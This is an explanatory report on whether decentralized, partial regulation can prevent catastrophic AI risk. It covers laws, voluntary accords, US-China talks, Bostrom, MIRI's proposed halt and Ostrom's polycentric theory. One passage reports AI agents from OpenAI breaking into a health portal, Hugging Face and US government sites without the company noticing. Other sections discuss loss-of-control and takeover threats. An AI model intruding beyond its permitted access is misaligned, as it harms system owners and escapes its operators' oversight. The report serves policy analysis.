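# The weakest-link objection to decentralized management of catastrophic AI risk

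## What decentralized management of AI risk is, and whom it covers

Decentralized management of AI risk means handling the dangers of very capable AI through many separate authorities (states, companies, standards bodies, groups of countries with partial agreements) with no single body over them. Political scientists call this polycentric governance, and it is roughly how the world handles AI at the end of 2026. The weakest-link objection is that if one reckless developer, or one country with lax rules, is enough to cause a global disaster, then safety needs universal coverage, meaning rules that bind every actor able to cause the harm. Defenders doubt that a single failure would usually be enough, and they doubt that a universal regime would close the gaps it is meant to close.

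Governments are already arguing about this. In one week in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. He asked each country's government for measures including licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, but did not mention a world regulator. Two months later, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges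 U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Decentralization is different from incomplete coverage, though people often confuse the two. If every government passed the same strict law, the system would be decentralized but have no gaps on paper. A central agency would leave large gaps if several major powers refused to join it. Current arrangements are both decentralized and incomplete.

### Catastrophic risk and three pathways to it

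A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm too large for a society to absorb and repair in the ordinary way, such as mass death, the collapse of essential infrastructure, or a permanent loss of human control over events. There is no agreed threshold, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a legal one at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A bad industrial accident would meet that threshold. The weakest-link objection is mostly about much larger events, whose damage crosses borders and which no court can remedy.

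Such a catastrophe could result from misuse. A person or group uses an AI model to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack on, say, a power grid, and the model does what its user wants. The attacker needs only access to a capable enough system.

Loss of control is a different failure, in which a very capable system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Less serious cases of systems acting against their operators' intentions happened repeatedly in 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, lists several involving agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June, and in July others hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models. OpenAI's agents also got into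 websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company did not notice these intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent lab. None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They are evidence that developers do not always know what their systems are doing, but not that developers could not switch them off.

The last pathway is conflict between states. Governments might hand military decisions to AI systems that escalate a crisis faster than people can follow, or one government might attack another to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. One pathway can also lead to another, since a state hit by a cyberattack from a runaway AI agent may be unable to tell quickly whether another state launched it deliberately.

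A rule would have to reach different parties for each pathway. Loss of control mainly involves frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable current systems and the resources to build them. Misuse also involves anyone who holds a copy of a dangerous model. Conflict involves governments, which most AI law does not regulate. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, but not war between states.

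### The laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the widest reach. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. A model is presumed to fall in this category once its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it) passes 10^25. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duties started in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

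In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters less for catastrophic risk than the term suggests, because "high-risk" in the Act means AI in settings such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The duties on the largest general-purpose models are in a separate chapter.

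In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the large ones must send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only in-house. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a safety standard that the plans must meet. The state can punish a company for breaking its plan or lying about it, but not for writing a weak one.

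New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass security assessments and register their algorithms if they offer people in mainland China a generative AI service that can shape public opinion. Regulators can order a company to stop offering a service. Much of the regulation concerns what a model may output, especially about politics, though a non-binding national framework on AI safety also covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. The Interim Measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the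 domestic public, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory is still only testing.

### Voluntary commitments

The US government has preferred voluntary oversight. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) called this a full circle, because on the first day of his second term, 17 months earlier, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order.

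Companies also have their own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They share a basic design, in which the company names dangerous capabilities (such as real help with a biological weapon), tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. A company can also limit who gets a model. Anthropic at first let only a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, use its Mythos model, and Fortune reported that it added another 150 organizations in June. A company can rewrite its own framework, but where SB 53 applies, it must follow the published version until it does.

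The most prominent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The name invites a misreading. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" wherever they used to say "artificial intelligence", so the accord concerns present frontier models as much as any future superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Each company should:

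- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model itself;
- have an internal team check that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to test the controls;
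- give an independent committee of its board oversight of all this, with reports from the auditors.

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They also agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards. The accord creates no legal requirement, though it allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

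Görgen points out that the audit reports go to the company's own board, and that no public authority receives them or can impose a sanction. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not specify them. Microsoft's chief executive attended the same White House lunch, but Microsoft is not one of the six signatories.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create another private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, Görgen writes, with a launch planned by early 2027. It would, among other tasks, define how companies report incidents. How it would fit with the accord is unsettled.

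### Between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have no treaty on AI risk. But after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts in the article valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

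Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear how serious an incident must be to require a warning.

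Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on the AI chips Chinese companies can get. Trump then told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) bases this account on Trump's description of the conversation. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulations to control the technology.

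The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Of everything described so far, this comes closest to addressing the conflict pathway directly. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

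### Who is inside and who is outside

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Enforceable? | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are | Yes, by fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Military and national-security projects; developers that stay out of the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | Developers abroad with no business in California, including open-weight ones; smaller models; federal and foreign state projects |
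| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers active in New York | From January 2027, up to $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same as for SB 53 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; developers volunteer models for review | No | Any developer that does not volunteer |
| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | No | All other companies, including open-weight developers abroad; state projects |
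| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Yes, regulators can halt a service | Models not on offer to the Chinese public; developers serving only other countries |
| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Only where a law such as SB 53 backs it | Companies with no framework; state projects |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | No | Every other state; companies, except through their governments |
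| Shenzhen understandings | The two governments | No | Every other state; what they require of developers is undefined |

Some developers are covered by several laws and voluntary commitments at once. OpenAI, for example, is subject to EU and California law and will soon be subject to New York law. It has also signed the accord and has its own framework. Other developers are covered by few or no laws or commitments.

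Developers of open-weight models abroad are one such group. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many. The EU's rules apply to an open-weight model above the systemic-risk threshold if its developer places it on the European market, but they give the AI Office little power over a developer with no business in Europe, and less over a stranger who downloads the model and removes its safeguards. The accord has no Chinese signatory.

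These rules mostly do not cover state projects either. The AI Act excludes systems built solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. California and New York cannot regulate the work of the federal government or a foreign army, and the Chinese measures concern services to the public. The Shenzhen understanding concerns the use of AI in major military operations, but not how either government builds it.

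Many other states have no law on frontier AI. A company in one of them that sells nothing in the EU, California or mainland China may have no AI-specific duties. In this report, a lax jurisdiction is a country whose rules or enforcement are weak enough to attract or shelter risky activity, whatever its government intends. A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement, or leaves it, while able to do what the agreement forbids. Most countries without an AI law are not holdouts, because they could not build a frontier model today.

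## The case that one uncovered developer is enough

A gap in the rules is dangerous only if somebody in it could do great harm and might actually do it. According to the weakest-link objection, that is the situation with the worst AI catastrophes. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Some harms from AI would reach the whole world, and nobody could reverse them.
2. One company or government could cause such a harm without help from the others.
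3. Of the actors able to cause it, at least one will eventually be reckless, mistaken or malicious.
4. Rules that bind only some of the capable actors leave that one free to act.
5. So partial rules do not prevent the catastrophe, however strict they are and however well everyone else follows them.

### What would have to be true

Irreversibility matters because societies usually deal with a rogue company after the damage, by compensating victims, prosecuting the people responsible and tightening the law. If the world could recover from a first AI disaster, governments could close the gap afterwards. The world might recover from many of the dangers people attribute to AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature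 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they list wars, cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks, but think humanity would probably survive them. They think it would be far harder to recover from an AI system capable enough to take power from humans permanently.

The claim that one actor could cause the harm assumes that the actor can get the chips, the researchers or a copy of the model, and that everyone else's defences fail. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course provider, describes a slightly looser version in an introduction to AI governance. A single organization might deploy a very capable system with the wrong goals, or a small fraction of businesses might deploy many less capable ones. The objection works in either case, as long as the uncovered minority is enough to cause the harm.

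AI Safety Fundamentals points out that even a well-meaning company could misjudge whether its system is safe, especially when the arguments for danger are theoretical and nothing similar has happened before. A company might also cut corners because it expects the winner to take everything, or because it would collect the profits while the rest of the world bore most of the risk. This risk is greater if developers learn to build powerful AI well before anyone learns to build it safely, because the number of companies able to make such a mistake grows in the meantime.

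Partial rules may restrain a reckless actor they don't legally bind, if pressure from the countries that have signed them works. A country that has signed nothing may still depend on those countries for chips, or fear what they would do to it.

The conclusion is only about prevention. Partial rules could still make a catastrophe less likely, or delay it, so someone who accepts the whole argument can consistently support them.

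Some people who make the argument accept only part of it. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed treaty gives the bluntest version, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes a milder case that does not depend on superintelligence. Ryan was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for democracies to coordinate their AI rules, share chips with one another and restrict their adversaries' access. Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever side their government was on, and that "risks that are global in consequence require governance that is global in reach". A closed coalition also can't easily inspect what happens outside it, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to follow them. These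 are good reasons to want broad membership, but they don't establish that the arrangement would fail if one country were missing.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known general version of the argument predates the current AI boom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 philosophy paper by Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

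Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilization, partly because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would eventually have failed, since other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Just a few hundred people, with motives ranging from ideology to extortion, could then have destroyed a few hundred cities.

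The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets the bar for devastation at the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

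- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

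Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table matches them with the pathways to an AI catastrophe.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | AI pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery | Misuse |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | "Safe first strike", where the side that attacks first survives | Conflict between states; loss of control during a race |
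| 2b | A great many actors each do slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming" | No close match; perhaps loss of control through many slightly unsafe systems |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its inventors miss | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | Loss of control that careful, cooperating developers failed to foresee |

The risk from misuse depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. Civilization probably survives if they produce one small nuclear device, but it probably lasts no more than a few years if they produce a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. An AI model could therefore threaten civilization by making biological weapons manageable for a small group, even if they remained too difficult for most people.

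This is where his argument comes closest to the weakest-link objection. With a pathogen like that, he writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to control what its citizens do. Reducing the number of dangerous people is not much of a substitute, since he guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%. (His own answer includes worldwide surveillance.)

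Loss of control is harder to classify. Bostrom discusses the Manhattan Project's investigation of whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Suppose the scientists had calculated a 1% chance of this, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Nobody would have wanted the disaster, but the incentives would have been those of Type 2a. An AI developer is in a similar position if it sees some chance of losing control of its next system and believes a rival is close behind. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create a Type-2a vulnerability, and says that one actor's decision to be more cautious "may not help much" against that type.

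However, if nobody recognizes the danger, the vulnerability is Type 0, and universal coverage is less useful. By definition, the main actors would go ahead even if they were coordinating well, because they would expect the project to do more good than harm. A world regulator with the same mistaken belief would approve it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His paper therefore can't settle whether AI is a black ball. But he does argue against waiting for clear evidence before building global institutions, because negotiations can take decades and the time between the first clear sign of a danger and when protection must be in place could be very short.

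### Why MIRI wants a halt to cover every country

Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise only the cautious would stop. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

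These figures, from November 2025, are estimates of how long others would need to reach the point where the leaders had stopped, not forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive. The authors say it is unclear how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. But if making it safe takes decades, which they consider possible, neither pause is nearly long enough.

The danger from a single holdout depends largely on how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve it in time, though they say their paper won't fully defend this view. If they are right, the only safe number of developers is zero, and carelessness matters little because even the most careful company would fail. If alignment is so easy that a hurried company gets it right by default, a holdout's project might be unwelcome but would not end in loss of control. Differences in care matter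 most between these extremes, where a careful developer would probably succeed and a careless one would probably fail.

In a later post about states that don't join the treaty, MIRI argues that one careless project outside the agreement could nullify the sacrifices of every country inside it. MIRI also concludes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker". The two claims are compatible because MIRI wants the halt to cover every country, and members would enforce it on those that don't sign, mainly by controlling the supply of chips and, as a last resort, by sabotage or military force.

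### How one gap weakens the rules elsewhere

A country outside the rules can cause trouble without building anything dangerous itself. MIRI describes several ways this could happen.

Researchers can move to a country outside the agreement. Relatively few people are able to advance frontier AI, so a handful of arrivals could make a big difference to a small program, and the countries they left would worry about losing more. A company could also open a laboratory there, and member governments might secretly move research there that they had promised not to do at home. A government that suspects others of running hidden projects has less reason to keep its own promise, even if none exist.

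Companies in the uncovered country can also undercut regulated ones, since they don't pay for safety measures or wait for approval. The regulated companies then have a reason to lobby their governments not to join the agreement, or to leave it. Moving abroad does less to help a company avoid a law that applies to sales, as the EU's AI Act does, unless the company gives up its European customers.

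Research outside the agreement could gradually make the rules obsolete. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed to train a dangerous system, so a limit on computing power that is safe today might not be safe later. MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. The cost of monitoring non-members is a more immediate problem. It is highest at the start, when many countries need monitoring and few share the cost, and this could put off small countries in particular.

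The most serious effect of a slowdown by only the careful developers is that they lose their lead, which makes the first superintelligence more likely to come from a developer that takes safety less seriously. Other governments might sabotage a country that raced to build superintelligence. But MIRI expects that if those governments had their own hardware and weren't sure they could stop that country, they might abandon the agreement and race as well.

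A company can decide to race without being reckless. Roger Dearnaley gave illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company thinks there is about an 80% chance that things go well if it builds AI quickly, but only 60% if one of its rivals does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing, even though the company thinks its own project has a one-in-five chance of going wrong. But every company can believe it is the careful one. If they all do, they all continue, each for reasons that would persuade it to slow down if the others did.

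No international halt on frontier AI exists, so all these effects are predictions. They are plausible, but nobody has measured how many researchers would move or how much business a regulated developer would lose.

### What happens when one company slows down

There is a little evidence on voluntary restraint. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay applies to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data before developers refine its behaviour. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely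 more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The delay probably has a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

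The estimate gives the weakest-link objection some support, but it does not prove that one company's restraint is useless when others carry on. Anthropic continued its research and development during the delay. A six-week pause in pretraining at every company in the world might not achieve much either if research continued.

Other measures would do more, according to forecasts from the same group and from two researchers who used its model. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that even this has a limited effect on when artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives, because researchers can meanwhile use the best model already available, which is only slightly worse. Larsen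 and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how much of its computing power a company can use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
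| The same 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | Larsen and Dean |

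All six figures depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure different milestones. Still, only the cap on computing power comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary. But a country that slows down may not lose its lead as quickly as this suggests. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, by training on their outputs or potentially by stealing them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too.

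Careful companies can also lead others to be more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account, and the pressure works only on developers that compete for the same people, so it would have little effect on a military laboratory abroad.

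Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was now refining them, as it would have done anyway.

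Fear of less careful rivals can also be an argument against stopping. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", while MIRI responds to the same fear by proposing a halt that covers those states too. Lifland's position is between these two. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

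## The case for many overlapping authorities

The theory behind decentralized management began with a dispute about American cities. In the 1950s, critics complained that metropolitan areas had too many local governments and called the result chaotic. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues replied in 1961 that a city region could work well without one government in charge. Ostrom later defined a polycentric order as one whose parts act independently and adjust to one another "within a general system of rules". Over the next three decades, researchers tested the idea, mainly on policing. They found that good metropolitan government needed small and medium-sized units as well as some large ones.

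Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people share resources such as forests and fisheries. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) applied polycentric theory to a global problem. Everyone gains from a stable climate whether or not they cut their own emissions, so each country does best by leaving the cuts to others. The standard theory of collective action predicts that nobody will act until an outside authority makes them, which for a global problem means a global authority. Ostrom thought the evidence from smaller groups contradicted this. Researchers had found plenty of free riding, but also many communities that wrote and enforced their own rules.

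Separate authorities can learn from one another. Berkeley, California, paid the upfront cost of solar panels and let property owners repay it through their property taxes over 20 years. Applicants claimed all of the $1.5 million pilot fund within ten minutes, and Colorado passed a law letting local governments do something similar. New York and California may soon provide a comparable test for AI, since they will have similar laws with different deadlines for reporting incidents.

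Overlapping authorities can also catch mistakes. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were close to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own model, which was flawed. The cod collapsed in 1992. An AI company can be wrong about its own systems in the same way, as OpenAI was about the intrusions that Transluce found.

Ostrom's other argument was that smaller authorities could act sooner than a global system. More than 180 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but the United States had not, and she saw little chance of an effective global system soon. Meanwhile, ten American states had agreed to cut emissions from power plants, and the European Union had started a trading scheme for about 10,000 industrial sites. Cole's *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015) says that other scholars took up this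 approach as the global talks stalled. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same case for AI policy, arguing that governments should agree on some safeguards now, learn from them and strengthen them later. OpenAI has an interest in how strict the first safeguards are, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Ostrom did not think local action was enough. She agreed that no country could solve climate change alone, said she was not challenging the need for global policies, and acknowledged that the cuts so far were smaller than scientists thought necessary. Her evidence shows that partial efforts can be useful, but not that they can prevent a catastrophe.

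### Do Ostrom's conditions hold for AI?

Ostrom expected people to cooperate only under certain conditions. They need to care about the long term and about their reputation for keeping promises, which usually means they expect to deal with one another again. They need reliable information and a way to talk. They also need to know who has agreed to what, and that somebody is checking whether people comply and can punish those who cheat.

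Leading AI companies often deal with one another. There are few of them, they recruit from the same pool of people, and those that signed the White House accord have promised to meet regularly. In the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), experts assessed the commitments to slow down that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September. But the prospect of future dealings restrains people only if they think their partners will be able to retaliate. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent lead has less reason to worry about its reputation.

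Monitoring is possible for developers that accept it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such monitoring seems to matter a lot. In a study Ostrom describes of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, regular monitoring by the group itself did more for the forest than the group's social ties, its dependence on the forest or its formal organization. But forest users can see when trees have been cut, whereas nobody outside a company can easily see what it is training, and once an open-weight model is public, nobody can watch everyone who runs it.

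Hiring auditors does not necessarily fix this. Under the Kyoto Protocol, consultants certified projects meant to reduce emissions in developing countries. Ostrom cites a review of 93 randomly chosen projects, which found that in most of them the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked, ignored instructions and spent only a few hours on each case. It is too early to know whether the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will do better.

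Sanctions are the condition least well met. SB 53's penalties are small for the largest developers. Other companies can refuse to work with a company that cheats, and researchers can refuse to join it, but neither refusal has much effect on a military laboratory. Hardly any of the "general system of rules" in Vincent Ostrom's definition exists at the international level. American cities could leave one another alone partly because they shared courts and a state government.

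Another difference is who benefits from restraint. A family that insulates its house saves money even if nobody else does, and its small cut in emissions helps whatever the neighbours do. Some AI safety measures also benefit the country that adopts them. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July 2026 that China would eventually restrict open-weight models with advanced hacking abilities, because they would endanger Chinese computers too. A country that stops work on superintelligence can expect no such benefit if it thinks another country will build it anyway.

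### The costs of a single authority

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at what the history of trade, environmental and other agreements implies for AI, and found arguments both for and against centralizing its governance.

| Consideration | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures that might conflict with its rules |
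| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, some overlapping, mean duplicate meetings and reports |
| Speed | Many bodies | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Ability to adapt | Many bodies | The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s |
| Wide membership against strict rules | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
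| Forum shopping (picking whichever institution suits you) | Either | Campaigners got a landmine ban by moving to a new forum; rich countries moved talks on intellectual property over poorer countries' protests |
| Coordination between policies | Either | Separate trade treaties merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

Negotiations take longer when more countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be slow even by these standards, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do.

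An industry can also capture, or gain control of, a central regulator more easily, since its lobbyists have only one target. But large companies and powerful states still have more influence than small ones over a patchwork of regulators, because only they can afford to send people to every meeting.

The argument about brittleness is the most relevant to catastrophe. If one institution is responsible for everything, its failure is total, whereas a patchwork of institutions collapses only if all its parts fail at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that overlapping authorities over AI provide "resilience through redundancy". This probably doesn't fully answer the weakest-link objection, though, because the two arguments are about different failures.

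Redundancy helps when a regulator stops working, but it helps much less when no regulator covers a developer, since that developer can cause a disaster while every institution is working normally.

Cihon and colleagues think that a well-designed central body could be good for AI, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They don't conclude that decentralization is better. In 2020 they advised watching whether the existing institutions were organizing themselves or failing.

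### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that safety requires keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit how many actors can get powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models.

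Supporters of overlapping authorities think nonproliferation will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training requires less computing power, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the same level of control. If a model leaks, a society that relied on nonproliferation has little else to protect it.

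Restricting AI to a few companies also creates new weaknesses. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study safety. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a related worry about limiting advanced AI to "the blessed few" and favors narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks.

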